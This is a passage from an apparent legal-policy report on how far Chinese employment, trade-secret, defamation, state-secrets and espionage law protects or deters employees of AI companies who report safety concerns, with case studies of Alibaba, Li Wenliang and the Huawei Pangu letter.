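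Most of the provisions in the table do not help her. She complained about a company, not officials, so Article 41 of the Constitution does not cover her report. Her manager holds no public office, so Article 254 does not apply unless an official abused his position to help the company punish her. She has no connection with food, accounts or official statistics, so the provisions for those fields do not help her either. She could argue that Article 101 of the Labour Law is worded broadly enough to cover any report to an authority, but the surrounding text is about labour inspection, and a falsified model test is not a labour violation.

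The remaining law that could protect her is the Work Safety Law. Article 54 forbids the company to dismiss her for reporting the falsified test if the test counts as a problem in the company's work-safety management.

Some arguments support that reading. The law aims to protect the lives and property of the public as well as the company's own workers, and Article 54 doesn't require the danger to threaten the person who reports it. The 2021 amendment also extended the law to new kinds of business. According to China Daily, companies in emerging industries must set up a safety system that covers everyone involved, and local governments can name a supervising body for businesses that have no clear supervisor. AI development is an emerging industry in the ordinary sense of the term.

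The rest of the statute makes the argument difficult. Article 1 states the law's aim as preventing work-safety accidents, Article 53 gives employees a right to know about dangers in their own workplaces and jobs, and one chapter covers accident rescue. Lawmakers extended the law to emerging industries largely because of the platform economy. China Labour Bulletin's *Will China's trade union finally live up to its obligations* describes the change as bringing food-delivery riders and other platform workers under the law, and the duties it lists include providing protective clothing and equipment. If a criminal used a released model to attack a hospital's computers, an arbitrator would probably not call that a work-safety accident, because the harm would occur far from the developer's premises and long after its engineers had finished their work.

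The engineer's argument would be much stronger if the tested model controlled machinery in her own company's laboratory, where a failure could injure staff. It would be weaker if the company had sold the model to a chemical plant, because Article 54 protects reports about the employee's own workplace and the accident would happen at a customer's site. Whether model risk counts as work safety therefore depends on where and how the model could cause harm. The risks that most worry AI safety researchers, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, are the least likely to qualify.

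An employee dismissed for reporting to a regulator would probably have to rely on ordinary dismissal law. The company would need to prove that it had a confidentiality rule, that it had told her about the rule and that her breach was serious. She could reply that no company rule can lawfully stop an employee from reporting to a regulator. Article 80 of the Labour Contract Law gives this argument some support, because it lets the labour authorities order a company to correct rules that conflict with the law. She might well win if the company had no other complaint against her. Her case would be weaker if she had taken documents without permission, because the company could then present that as the reason for her dismissal.

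The Criminal Law gives an employee some reassurance if her report turns out to be wrong. Article 243 punishes people who invent facts to have someone prosecuted, but exempts those who make a mistaken report without meaning to frame anyone. The exemption covers only that offence and would not stop the company from dismissing her.

### The Alibaba case

The 2021 dismissal that reviewers held against Alibaba shows how a company can use its own rules against someone who speaks out. On 27 July that year, the employee, identified in the Chinese press only by her surname, Zhou, was on a business trip to Jinan. She said that a client groped her and that her manager, surnamed Wang, later sexually assaulted her. According to Quartz, she said she woke up to find Wang kissing and touching her.

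Zhou said managers ignored her internal complaints. She then protested in the company cafeteria with a banner and posted her account on Alibaba's internal network. Other employees copied it to Weibo, a Chinese social media site, where it caused a public outcry. Alibaba then fired Wang, and two senior managers resigned. Daniel Zhang, then chief executive, called Zhou a "traumatized colleague" and promised change from the top.

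Within the same month, Alibaba also dismissed the ten colleagues who had spread the story. *Alibaba fires the staffers who leaked the sexual assault allegations* (Liu and Huang, 2021) reported that the stated reason was a breach of company policies on exposing content from internal forums. The dismissals show how little protection Chinese law gives to public disclosure. Alibaba took their colleague's complaint seriously enough to fire the manager, but still treated the leak as misconduct.

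Alibaba dismissed Zhou herself on 25 November. According to Quartz, the "false information" in the dismissal letter was her statement that the company had known about the assault and taken no action. The accusation is hard to reconcile with Alibaba's earlier admission, noted in Fortune's *Alibaba fires the employee who accused her manager of sexual assault* (2021), that it had mishandled its first response to her complaint. DW reported that the letter also criticised her protest in the cafeteria.

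People Matters, a human-resources news site, reported that the letter also cited a clause in Alibaba's code of conduct against publicising "inappropriate remarks" to the outside world, and that Zhou received no severance. That fits a dismissal under Article 39, which requires the company to show a serious breach and exempts it from paying severance. Alibaba's Code of Ethics contains a general promise against retaliation, but the company still used a different rule to dismiss someone who had reported misconduct. A written exception for whistleblowing would have to apply to every company rule to prevent this.

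None of the six anti-retaliation provisions clearly protected Zhou. She had complained to her managers and colleagues about sexual assault, not about officials, work-safety management, food or accounts. China's Civil Code required employers to prevent sexual harassment, but Sixth Tone's *Alibaba's Night of Shame* (2021) pointed out that the Code set no penalty for those that failed to. Her main remedy was to challenge her dismissal, which would have required Alibaba to prove that her statement was false or that she had seriously broken its rules.

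Li Yonghe, the vice-president who sued Zhou for defamation, filed the lawsuit in December 2021, within weeks of her losing her job. According to the Future of Life Institute, he denied having ignored her complaint and claimed that her accusations had damaged his reputation. Ordinary protection against unfair dismissal does not prevent such lawsuits.

Prosecutors in Jinan dropped the sexual assault case against Wang, according to The China Project's *Alibaba 'believes in justice and kindness' after court drops sexual assault case*. The client, Zhang Guo, received 18 months in prison in June 2022 for indecently assaulting Zhou, as Cao (2022) reported in *Man gets 18 months in prison for indecent acts against Alibaba employee*. The conviction confirmed part of her account but did not settle whether Alibaba had ignored her complaint, the claim for which it had dismissed her. No arbitration or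 court ruling on her dismissal has come to light, nor has any outcome in Li's lawsuit.

Chinese arbitration panels and courts do rule against large companies, and Alibaba lost to Ding three times before it won. DW's report on the case therefore goes too far in claiming that China has workplace protections but no viable legal way of enforcing them. Still, enforcement is slow, and the protections do little for an employee whose company can find a rule that she has broken.

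### How far FLI's sentence holds

The Future of Life Institute's statement is correct with respect to AI safety, because no Chinese statute expressly forbids a company to punish an employee for reporting a dangerous model. The Work Safety Law could cover a few cases in which a model might cause an accident at the developer's own premises, but an engineer would be unwise to risk her job on that reading.

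China has a general whistleblower framework only if the term includes separate rules for separate sectors, and even then the framework is incomplete. It has no single law that covers every industry and sets out which reports are protected. The United States has no such law for private companies at federal level either, and relies on separate statutes for areas such as finance and aviation. Chinese law explicitly protects workers from dismissal for reporting their own food company or a safety hazard in their factory. The clearer difference is that California has passed a whistleblower law specifically for frontier AI, whereas China has not.

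A Chinese AI company that dismisses a whistleblower has to name a lawful ground and prove it. Because the sentence leaves out employment law, a reviewer who relied on it could conclude that the company doesn't have to give a reason.

The rules on dismissal also give a Chinese company's whistleblowing policy more legal force than the sentence implies. Article 39 lets a company dismiss an employee who has seriously broken its rules, so the company can decide in advance that certain reports are not a breach. If its rules stated that staff may report a falsified safety test to the Cyberspace Administration whatever their confidentiality agreements say, it would struggle to persuade an arbitrator that an engineer who did so had committed serious misconduct. The company could not exempt her from secrecy law or prevent an executive from suing her personally, but it could give her much of the protection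 against dismissal that the statutes leave out, without waiting for an AI law.

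## Non-disparagement clauses, confidentiality agreements and defamation

A Chinese AI company's own rules can protect a whistleblower from dismissal, but she may have signed agreements that restrict what she can say. Several laws also restrict what she can say, even if she signed nothing. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asks only about the agreements. Its survey question covers employment, separation and settlement agreements, and the most favourable answer is that they contain no terms that could deter a safety disclosure. In the 2026 policy scores, Anthropic and Google received 9 out of 10 for a written exception to such terms, and OpenAI received 7. The other six companies, including all three Chinese ones, received 0.

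Deleting its non-disparagement clauses would not be enough for a Chinese company to truthfully answer "no such restrictions". It would still have confidentiality terms or similar measures, because Chinese law protects information as a trade secret only if the owner has taken steps to keep it secret. The answer would be true only if the exceptions to those terms were so wide that nothing in the contracts could deter an engineer from disclosing a danger, even to a journalist. OpenAI's answer, that its terms limit only some public disclosures, is a more realistic model.

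### Confidentiality duties and non-competes

Article 23 of the Labour Contract Law allows a company and an employee to agree that she will keep its trade secrets and related intellectual property confidential. The company does not necessarily have to pay her for this, as Beijing's labour arbitration authorities explained in a set of model cases in 2023.

Article 23 also allows the company to add a non-compete, a promise not to work for a competitor or start a competing business after leaving. Under Article 24, a company can impose one only on senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality, and for no more than two years. The company must pay the former employee every month while the restriction lasts. If the contract sets no amount, the former employee is entitled to 30 per cent of their average monthly pay, or the local minimum wage if that is higher, under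 the Supreme People's Court's 2020 interpretation on labour disputes. An engineer who earned 80,000 yuan a month would receive 24,000 yuan a month.

A non-compete gives the company leverage over people who leave, even though it does not restrict speech. Under the same interpretation, the company can release a former employee from the restriction at any time, at a cost of up to three extra months' compensation. It could therefore release engineers who leave quietly and hold a critic to the full two years. FLI's question does not mention non-competes, perhaps because most of the leading American developers are based in California, where nearly all such agreements are unenforceable.

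Chinese companies have used non-competes widely. The law firm Guantao describes employers that had every recruit sign one without considering whether the job required it. In 2025 the authorities tried to limit this. A second interpretation by the Supreme People's Court, in force since 1 September, allows an employee who never had access to trade secrets or related confidential matters to have the clause declared ineffective. If the employee did have access, a court can strike out any part of the restriction that goes beyond what the secrets justify.

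Three days later the labour ministry issued similar guidelines on non-competes. Under the guidelines, companies should first identify their trade secrets, assess whether a non-compete is necessary, and prefer less drastic measures, such as encrypting data and limiting who can see it. They were issued for companies' reference, so they are not binding. Neither document helps safety staff much, because an engineer who tests unreleased models for dangerous capabilities knows trade secrets and is therefore among the people a company may still bind with a non-compete.

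### Penalty clauses and separation agreements

Under Article 25 of the Labour Contract Law, an employment contract cannot make an engineer pay a 500,000 yuan penalty for criticising the company. The article allows a company to set a penalty against an employee in only two cases: when she leaves early after the company has paid for special training, and when she breaks a non-compete.

A fixed penalty for leaking confidential information is probably unenforceable too, since Article 23 mentions a penalty only for breaking a non-compete. The company can still claim compensation under Article 90 for losses from a breach of confidentiality, but it has to prove them, and the harm from an engineer's remark that its safety report was thin would be hard to quantify.

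Chinese employment law is stricter with companies about non-disparagement agreements than American law is. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that US law usually lets adults sign away any rights they choose unless the contract would violate an important public policy. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Meta director, faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach of her non-disparagement agreement, a term that would be invalid in a Chinese employment contract.

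But Wynn-Williams signed that agreement when she left, and Chinese law is less clear about separation agreements. Article 35 of the 2020 interpretation upholds an agreement on the terms of departure if it breaks no mandatory rule of law and the company did not use fraud, coercion or the employee's desperation to obtain it. A court can also cancel one that is clearly unfair. A former employee could argue that Article 25 is a mandatory rule, so the penalty is as invalid in a separation agreement as in an employment contract. The company could reply that Article 25 protects people who need to keep their jobs, whereas she had already left and took money for her silence. If a court agreed with the company, ordinary contract law would apply, and the court could reduce an excessive penalty but would not have to cancel it.

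A company can also avoid the word "penalty" by making part of the payment conditional on silence. Equity is another way around Article 25. Staff at Fuanna, a Chinese home-textiles company, held shares in it and had promised to compensate it if they resigned within a set period. Shenzhen courts enforced the promise as an ordinary contract between a company and its shareholders. An AI company that tied an engineer's shares to a promise not to criticise it could make the same argument, so a threat like OpenAI's in 2024 might be easier to enforce in China than a cash penalty.

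Neither a non-disparagement clause nor a confidentiality agreement should stop someone from reporting a crime to the authorities, because China's Civil Code invalidates contracts that offend public order. But a former employee may stay silent if she isn't confident that this protects her.

### Trade secrets

An engineer who has not signed a confidentiality agreement can still break trade-secret law. The main statute is the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which China revised in June 2025, with effect from 15 October. It has no exception for whistleblowers, but the more detailed rules that China's State Administration for Market Regulation issued in February 2026 do include one. These rules took effect on 1 June and replaced provisions from 1995 that, according to CMS's *China Released Provisions on the Protection of Trade Secrets* (2026), had been revised only slightly, in 1998.

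The new rules define trade secrets broadly. In the English translation in China IP Law Update's *China’s State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Regulations* (2026), the definition includes data, algorithms and code, and Article 7 adds that failed experimental data can have commercial value. An AI company could therefore claim the results of a worrying safety test as a trade secret. Under Article 12, an employee's duty to protect such information can come from company rules or good faith, even if no contract mentions it.

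The whistleblower exception is in Article 15. It resembles the immunity in the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, but there are important differences:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the disclosure | Only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law | To expose illegal acts, protect national security or the public interest, or meet similar needs |
| Permitted recipients | Government officials and attorneys | State bodies, statutory bodies with administrative functions, and their staff |
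| Main condition | Made in confidence | Made in accordance with the law |
| Effect | Immunity from civil and criminal liability | The disclosure "generally" does not count as infringement |
| Source | Federal statute | Rules issued by a government department |

The Chinese exception covers more kinds of danger than the American immunity does. An American engineer who reports a dangerous but lawful model does not qualify for the immunity, because she is not reporting a suspected violation. A Chinese engineer can argue that her report protects the public interest. Her argument is slightly stronger under the Chinese text than under the English translation, because the Chinese list of purposes ends with a word meaning "and so on".

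It also gives her less certainty. China IPR's *New Trade Secret Protection Rules in China* (2026) stresses that these are rules, although many commentators have called them regulations, which rank higher. The market regulator will probably follow its own exception, but a court hearing the company's claim for damages, or a criminal case, does not have to. An exception that "generally" applies offers little reassurance when the Criminal Law allows up to ten years in prison for the most serious trade-secret offences.

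Whistleblowers may also be liable for how they collect evidence. Under Article 10, sending trade secrets to a personal email account or cloud drive without authorisation is improper. The exception in Article 15 mentions disclosing secrets to the state but not acquiring them. If an engineer emails herself the deleted results of a cyberattack test and then gives them to the Cyberspace Administration, the exception may protect the report but leave her liable for the email. She would be safer describing what she saw and telling officials where to find the files. Even asking a lawyer for advice carries some risk, because the Chinese exception, unlike the American one, doesn't mention lawyers.

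The exception does not cover public disclosure. An engineer who gives the same test results to a newspaper could face a fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million in serious cases. Under Article 14, a journalist who publishes them may also be infringing if he knew, or should have known, that the engineer had broken her duty. The US immunity does not cover disclosures to the press either, so the two countries differ much less on this than on reputation and rumours.

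### Reputation and rumours

Trade-secret law restricts true statements. The laws on reputation and rumours mainly target false ones, but a whistleblower may be unable to prove that what she said is true.

Article 1024 of the Civil Code protects the reputation of companies as well as people. Article 1025 provides a defence for news reporting and public criticism in the public interest, which a whistleblower could try to use. She would lose it if she invented or distorted facts, used insulting language, or repeated someone else's seriously inaccurate claim without making reasonable checks. Whether her checks were reasonable depends partly on how reliable the source was and how easily she could have verified the claim.

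Suppose an engineer posts online that her company hid a dangerous test result. If she ran the test herself, she has a strong factual case, but the proof is probably on the company's servers, and copying it could break trade-secret law. People other than her employer can also sue her. The former Alibaba vice-president Li Yonghe sued his colleague Zhou in his own name, and a promise by the company might not have stopped him.

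False statements can also be crimes. Article 246 of the Criminal Law punishes serious defamation of a person with up to three years in prison. Under a 2013 judicial interpretation, an online post can count as serious once it has 5,000 views or 500 reposts. The victim normally has to bring the case, but the state can prosecute if the post seriously harms social order or national interests. Article 221 covers false statements about companies and their products, with a sentence of up to two years in prison.

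Both offences require the accused to have invented facts, so an honest mistake should not lead to a conviction, but it can still lead to detention. In January 2018 police from Inner Mongolia travelled to Guangzhou and detained Tan Qindong, a doctor who had written an online article calling a popular medicinal liquor a poison. The police suspected him of damaging the product's reputation. They released him on bail after about three months, when the country's top prosecution body found that the evidence was insufficient.

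Chinese police can act against rumours without going to court. The Public Security Administration Punishments Law allows them to detain someone for up to ten days for disturbing public order by spreading rumours. They can also summon a person and issue a written reprimand, as they did with Li Wenliang.

Li was an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital. On 30 December 2019 he told a private chat group of former classmates that seven people linked to a local seafood market had SARS. He soon added that doctors had confirmed a coronavirus but were still identifying the type, and he asked the group not to pass the message on. Screenshots spread anyway. On 3 January 2020 the police had him sign a reprimand accusing him of making untrue statements that had disturbed social order. He caught the new virus, which causes Covid-19, and died on 7 February.

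The state later accepted that the police had been wrong. In late January an article on the Supreme People's Court's social media account argued that the warnings of SARS were not entirely made up, and that the public might have benefited from believing them. In March, after Li had died, a national investigation found the reprimand improper, and Wuhan police withdrew it and apologised to his family.

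Li's case is close to what an AI engineer might face. He had no contract with the police and broke no non-disparagement clause, and his warning was right about the danger despite one wrong detail. Early warnings about AI are likely to have similar flaws. For example, an engineer might say that a model can design a biological weapon when tests showed only that it gave useful help with some of the steps. Li's case shows that police can punish someone for a warning before anyone has established whether it is true. But it is not a reliable guide to how they would treat a complaint about a chatbot, because it came at the start of an epidemic that officials were trying to play down.

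### The Huawei letter

An anonymous letter about Huawei, the telecommunications company, in July 2025 is the closest China has come to a public disclosure by an AI developer's own staff. FLI does not grade Huawei, and the letter was more about honesty than safety, but its author faced many of the risks that a safety whistleblower would.

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, an open-source language model, on 30 June. On 4 July an account called HonestAGI posted an analysis on GitHub, a code-sharing site, claiming that the model closely resembled Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. The analysis found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' attention parameters, the numbers that control how a model relates words to each other (Zhang, 2025). The author, who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, also pointed to an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's code.

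Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which built the model, denied the claim the next day. The lab said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* adds that the lab acknowledged using other open-source code and said it had followed the relevant standards. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, but The Decoder found an archived copy still available.

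The anonymous letter went further. Its writer, posting on GitHub as HW-whistleblower, claimed to belong to the Pangu team at Noah's Ark Lab. According to Feedbagel's *Huawei Accused of Cloning and Renaming Qwen and DeepSeek Models*, a summary on a news aggregator, the letter alleged that another Huawei team had renamed Alibaba and DeepSeek models and presented them as its own work.

Little of this has been confirmed. The copyright notice is consistent with both Huawei's account and its critics', because open-source licences normally require developers who reuse code to keep the notice. The correlation is suggestive but indirect. Pangu Pro MoE cannot be a simple copy of the Qwen model, because it has 72 billion parameters and Qwen has 14 billion. Huawei could still have built it from the smaller model through further training, which HonestAGI suspected and Huawei denied. Nobody has publicly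 established who wrote the letter or whether the author worked at Huawei.

The author's legal risk depended on whether the letter was true:

- **If the claims were true**, the author had a good answer to a defamation claim but may have revealed trade secrets, since details of how a company trained its models are the kind of technical information that the law protects. Publishing on GitHub would not qualify for an exception limited to state bodies.
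- **If the author had invented the claims**, they revealed no secret but could have amounted to defamation of the managers involved or criminal damage to Huawei's commercial reputation. The police could also have treated the letter as a rumour.
- **If the author was honest but mistaken**, the criminal offences should not have applied, but Huawei could still have sued over its reputation, and the author would have had to rely on the public-interest defence.

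In all three cases, Huawei could have tried to dismiss the author for breaking company rules. A non-disparagement clause would have added little to these risks. The author's main protection was anonymity.

Sending the same letter to the market regulator would have been much safer for the author. Misleading claims about a product can break the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, so the author could have argued that the report exposed an illegal act. The author instead posted it on GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and posting on a foreign platform can raise further problems under secrecy law.

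### Which restraints a company can lift

FLI's criterion suits American companies better than Chinese ones because it does not capture the main restraint on public disclosure in China. At OpenAI, the non-disparagement clause was the main obstacle to truthful criticism that revealed no secrets. If a Chinese company deleted every such clause, its staff would still face claims for damage to reputation, criminal defamation law and the police. A Chinese company's score on this item, whether zero or 10, therefore reveals little about how free its staff are to speak publicly.

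The criterion is more useful for reports to regulators. Article 12 of the trade-secret rules forbids disclosures that break a duty of confidentiality or go against the owner's requirements, and the Criminal Law uses similar wording. If a company's policy allows staff to give test results to the Cyberspace Administration, an engineer who does so violates neither the duty nor the requirements. A written exception could protect her from a trade-secret claim as well as from dismissal, without her having to rely on an exception that only "generally" applies. The written exception would do the company little harm, because the officials who receive such a report are not its competitors.

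A company could go further by promising not to take legal action over safety disclosures made in good faith. Such a promise matters in China because enforcing many of the laws depends on a complaint from the company. The company decides whether to sue over its own reputation, and a trade-secret case would be hard to prove without its evidence. FLI's survey already lists legal action against a whistleblower as a form of retaliation that a policy can prohibit.

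A company cannot make such a promise on behalf of the police, prosecutors or an executive who sues in his own name. It also cannot permit the disclosure of a state secret. Under Article 28 of the trade-secret rules, business information that is also a state secret falls under the secrecy law, where the company's consent has no effect.

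## State secrets, work secrets and espionage law

The limits that secrecy law places on a whistleblower depend on whether her company holds state secrets. Most safety tests at a private AI developer probably do not produce them. Espionage law covers a much wider range of information, but only in dealings with foreigners.

### How information becomes a state secret

China revised its State Secrets Law in February 2024, with effect from 1 May. Article 2 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) defines a state secret as information that has a vital bearing on national security and interests, has been classified through a legal procedure, and may be known only to a limited group for a set time. Dangerous information is therefore not automatically a state secret.

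Article 13 lists the fields that state secrets can come from, including defence, diplomacy, the economy, and science and technology. AI research would usually fall under the last of these, which the law describes only as "secrets concerning science and technology". The information must also be something that could harm national security or interests if leaked, which would easily be true of a weakness in a military targeting system but not of a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users.

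China classifies state secrets at three levels. Leaking top secret information would cause extremely serious harm, and the information can normally stay classified for up to 30 years. Leaking secret information would cause serious harm, and the normal limit is 20 years. For confidential information, the harm would be ordinary and the limit is 10 years.

Central and provincial state bodies can classify information at all three levels, and city-level bodies can classify it at the lower two, according to the Chinese text in NPC Observer's comparison of the old and new versions of the law, *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024). These bodies can also authorise other institutions to classify information. The State Council's 2024 implementing regulations require written authorisation and forbid the authorised institution from delegating that authority further.

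An ordinary AI company therefore can't hide an embarrassing test result by marking it secret. Article 22 forbids secrecy markings on anything that is not a state secret. A company that does classified work may have more power, since interim rules from 2014 let state bodies authorise contractors to classify specific matters in classified research or production.

Officials classify information using detailed lists for each field. The national secrecy administration draws up these lists, alone or with other central bodies, but the law requires it to publish them only within the relevant circles. An engineer at a private company may therefore be unable to read the list that determines whether her finding is secret.

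### Information certified as secret after a leak

If an institution finds information that seems to meet the legal definition of a state secret but is not on any list, the implementing regulations require it to choose a provisional classification level, protect the information and refer the question to the secrecy administration within ten working days. The administration then has ten working days to decide. If institutions disagree about information that is already classified, they must apply the highest level proposed until they get a ruling. The regulations let institutions raise such objections but do not mention individual employees.

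After a leak, investigators can ask the national or provincial secrecy administration to certify whether the leaked information was a state secret and, if so, at what level. The administration normally has 30 days to answer and can take another 30. An employee may therefore learn the official status of what she disclosed only when she is already under investigation.

This fits badly with Article 2, which makes a legal procedure part of the definition. The regulations require the administration to apply secrecy law and the lists, but do not clearly exclude certifying information that nobody had classified before the leak, so the employee may have had no marking to look for.

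A missing secrecy marking gives even less protection when the recipient is foreign. Under the Supreme People's Court's *Interpretations of Certain Issues Regarding the Specific Laws to be Used* (2000), a person who illegally supplies unmarked information to a foreigner can be guilty of supplying state secrets if prosecutors show that the person knew, or should have known, that it concerned national security and interests.

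### Work secrets, trade secrets and intelligence

Chinese law protects several other kinds of information that people easily confuse with state secrets:

| Category | What it covers | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| State secret | Matters of national security and interests that an authorised body has classified | Disclosure to anyone not cleared to know it |
| Work secret | Unclassified information from a state body's work whose leak would have some adverse effect | Discipline, mainly for officials |
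| Trade secret | Valuable commercial information that a company keeps confidential | Claims by the company, fines and, in serious cases, prosecution |
| Intelligence | Information about national security and interests that is not public or that rules say should not be | Prosecution for supplying it to a foreign recipient |
| Other national-security material | Any other document, data, material or article related to national security or interests | Treatment as espionage if someone provides it illegally in collusion with a foreign party |

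Work secrets entered the State Secrets Law in 2024. The October 2023 draft had described the harm from a leak as hindering a state body's work or damaging national security or the public interest. The final version requires only the vaguer "certain adverse effects". Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* concedes that the provision adds ambiguity but argues that it is aimed mainly at government staff. The implementing regulations support that reading because they punish a serious leak with the kind of discipline that applies to officials.

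An AI company could still see work secrets. For example, a regulator might show it an unpublished draft testing standard, which could be the regulator's work secret. The company's own test results would not become work secrets just because they were sensitive.

Trade secret infringement is serious enough to be a crime when losses or illegal gains exceed 300,000 yuan, according to the Supreme People's Court's *SPC and SPP issue judicial interpretation clarifying criminal threshold for trade secret* (2025). For state secrets and intelligence, the penalty depends on the classification level and the damage to the country.

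The "intelligence" category matters most to a whistleblower who is considering talking to someone abroad. Article 111 of the Criminal Law, translated in the Federation of American Scientists' *Chinese Intelligence-Related Legal Documents*, punishes anyone who steals, gathers, buys or illegally provides state secrets or intelligence for a foreign organisation or person. Under the Supreme People's Court's definition, information can count as intelligence without being formally classified. Supplying intelligence carries up to five years in prison in less serious cases, five to ten years if doing so seriously harms national security, and ten years to life if the harm is especially serious. The most serious cases can carry the death penalty.

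Which offence applies depends heavily on who receives the information. The same interpretation treats sending state secrets or intelligence to foreigners over the internet as a crime under Article 111. It applies a different offence, Article 398, to publishing material online, and there it mentions only state secrets, not intelligence. An employee who tells a Chinese journalist about an unclassified danger may break trade-secret law, but Article 111 would not normally apply unless she was supplying the information for someone abroad.

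The National People's Congress's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) extended the definition of espionage beyond state secrets and intelligence to any other material "related to national security or interests". Faegre Drinker's *China Enacts Updated Counterespionage Law, Increasing Risks for Multinationals Operating in China* points out that the law does not define that phrase. But a Chinese employee who provides such material commits espionage under this clause only if she colludes with a foreign party or is instigated or funded by one.

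### When an AI company holds state secrets

Every company and citizen in China must guard state secrets, but most of the detailed obligations apply only to institutions that handle them. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* likewise concludes that the 2024 revision mainly affects government agencies and enterprises with access to state secrets.

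A private AI company could gain access to state secrets by building a system for the military, integrating a model into a classified government network or joining a classified research project. Weapons research and the integration of classified information systems require a formal secrecy qualification. To do classified work, a company must normally have existed for at least a year, have no criminal record, have had no leak in the past year and staff the work with Chinese citizens. The state body that commissions a classified contract must set its secrecy level and sign a confidentiality agreement with the company.

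State-funded research does not have to be classified. A Chinese standard for labelling science and technology reports has three levels for state secrets and two lower levels, restricted and open. The restricted level covers sensitive information or technical know-how. A company could therefore hold a restricted report from a government project without holding a state secret.

Employees in classified posts must pass vetting, take secrecy training and sign a pledge. They need permission to leave China, and the authorities must refuse it if they believe the trip would endanger national security or cause major losses to national interests. For a period after these employees leave the job, secrecy rules restrict where they may work and travel. Ross (2024) notes in *China Revised the State Secrets Law* that they can still need approval to travel after leaving. Their duty to protect the secrets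 they know continues after the restricted period ends. The law provides for compensation for employees whose rights these restrictions affect.

An engineer who works only on a commercial chatbot would not normally hold a classified post, even if another department of her company has a defence contract. But she could still face a travel ban under the Counter-Espionage Law. The Ministry of State Security can stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country for a set period, even without suspecting them of a crime, if it believes they might harm national security or cause significant losses to national interests once abroad.

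### Reported travel restrictions

In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States, according to a Reuters summary (Timsina, 2025, *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*). The Journal relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. The authorities reportedly feared that travellers might reveal confidential information about China's progress, or that the United States might detain executives and use them as bargaining chips.

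This was advice rather than a formal ban, according to GZERO Media (2025), and it came from officials in technology hubs including Beijing and Shanghai. The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* adds that those who traveled had to report in detail on whom they met. It also describes the advice as covering Western countries generally, while Reuters mentions only the United States.

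These articles all summarise the Journal's report, so they do not corroborate one another. No official document has come to light, and neither the White House nor China's State Council Information Office immediately responded to requests for comment, according to The Standard's *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*. The report is plausible, since Chinese law already restricts travel by people who hold state secrets, but it has not been independently confirmed.

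In March 2025 The Information, an American technology news site, reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely and that High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind the company, was holding their passports. The report also relied on unnamed sources, and it does not establish that these employees held state secrets. If it is true, the employer may have imposed the restriction itself, perhaps at the request of officials.

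Restrictions like these would make it harder for an employee to leave China and speak from abroad, where her employer and the police would have less power over her. If she had to report her foreign contacts, she would also find it harder to consult an overseas researcher privately. The restrictions would not stop her from reporting a danger to a Chinese regulator.

### A biological-weapons finding

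Suppose an engineer at a private Chinese AI company discovers in a test that the company's model gives serious help with making biological weapons. The company ran the test for its own purposes, without a government contract, and nobody has classified the result.

**She tells the compliance office.** Secrecy law does not forbid this. But if the test belonged to a classified project, she could tell only people cleared to know about it, who might not include the compliance officer, and she could not describe the result in an ordinary email. The Future of Life Institute gives companies credit for a reporting channel run by an outside provider, but such a channel would be unsuitable for classified information unless the provider was cleared.

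**She tells a Chinese regulator.** She can report the unclassified result to the Cyberspace Administration without breaking secrecy law, and the trade-secret exception for disclosures to state bodies may protect her too. Officials might then classify the finding. That would not make her earlier report unlawful, but she would have to keep the finding secret from then on. If the finding was already classified when she reported it, she could not assume that every regulator was entitled to see it, and she should not submit it through a public website. She would be safest approaching the secrecy administration or the body that commissioned the project.

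**Telling a foreign researcher** is by far her most dangerous choice, even though the result is unclassified. A prosecutor could argue that an unpublished finding about biological weapons concerns national security and is therefore intelligence. Article 111 has no exception for disclosures in the public interest. She could reply that the finding concerns the safety of a commercial product, and her argument would be stronger if the company had already published similar results. If anyone could download the model, the researcher might be able to repeat the test without her help.

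Meeting the researcher in Beijing might not solve the problem. State Council rules issued in 2017 under the earlier Counter-Espionage Law counted foreign nationals living in China as "overseas individuals", and the Chinese branches of foreign organisations as overseas organisations. If she sent test data abroad, she could also break the rules on cross-border data transfers.

### What the law forbids and what it discourages

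In the example, secrecy law clearly allows the internal report and, in most circumstances, the report to the regulator. It would clearly forbid her from giving the foreign researcher a classified result. It is less clear whether she could share an unclassified one, because the law does not specify how closely information must relate to national security to count as intelligence.

An employee who wants to obey the law has few ways to resolve that doubt. She may have no access to the classification lists, and the official certification may come only after she has spoken. An investigation would harm her even if it ended without charges. State security officers can inspect her electronic devices, summon her for questioning that can last up to 24 hours in complex cases and, if they suspect espionage, have her stopped at the border. She might therefore avoid discussing any safety problem with a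 foreigner, even one the law would let her discuss.

Ross expects the provision on work secrets to encourage this kind of self-censorship. In The Cipher Brief's *China's New State Security Rules Spark Fears Among Foreign Businesses*, Bates Gill of the Asia Society calls the 2024 revision a major step in a long effort to "restrict access to information". Both were writing about business and information in general. No prosecution of a Chinese AI employee for a safety disclosure has come to light, so the size of the effect on AI staff is unknown. The lack of known prosecutions could mean that the authorities are tolerant, or that employees have been too cautious to make such disclosures.

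Chinese secrecy law requires the secrecy administration to accept reports of suspected violations and protect the lawful rights of those who make them. Improperly marking information as a state secret is itself a violation, so an employee could report her company for marking an ordinary safety test as secret to hide it. The Counter-Espionage Law provides rewards and confidentiality for people who report spies. Neither law offers comparable protection to someone who reveals a secret to warn the public.

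### Classified information in the United States and Europe

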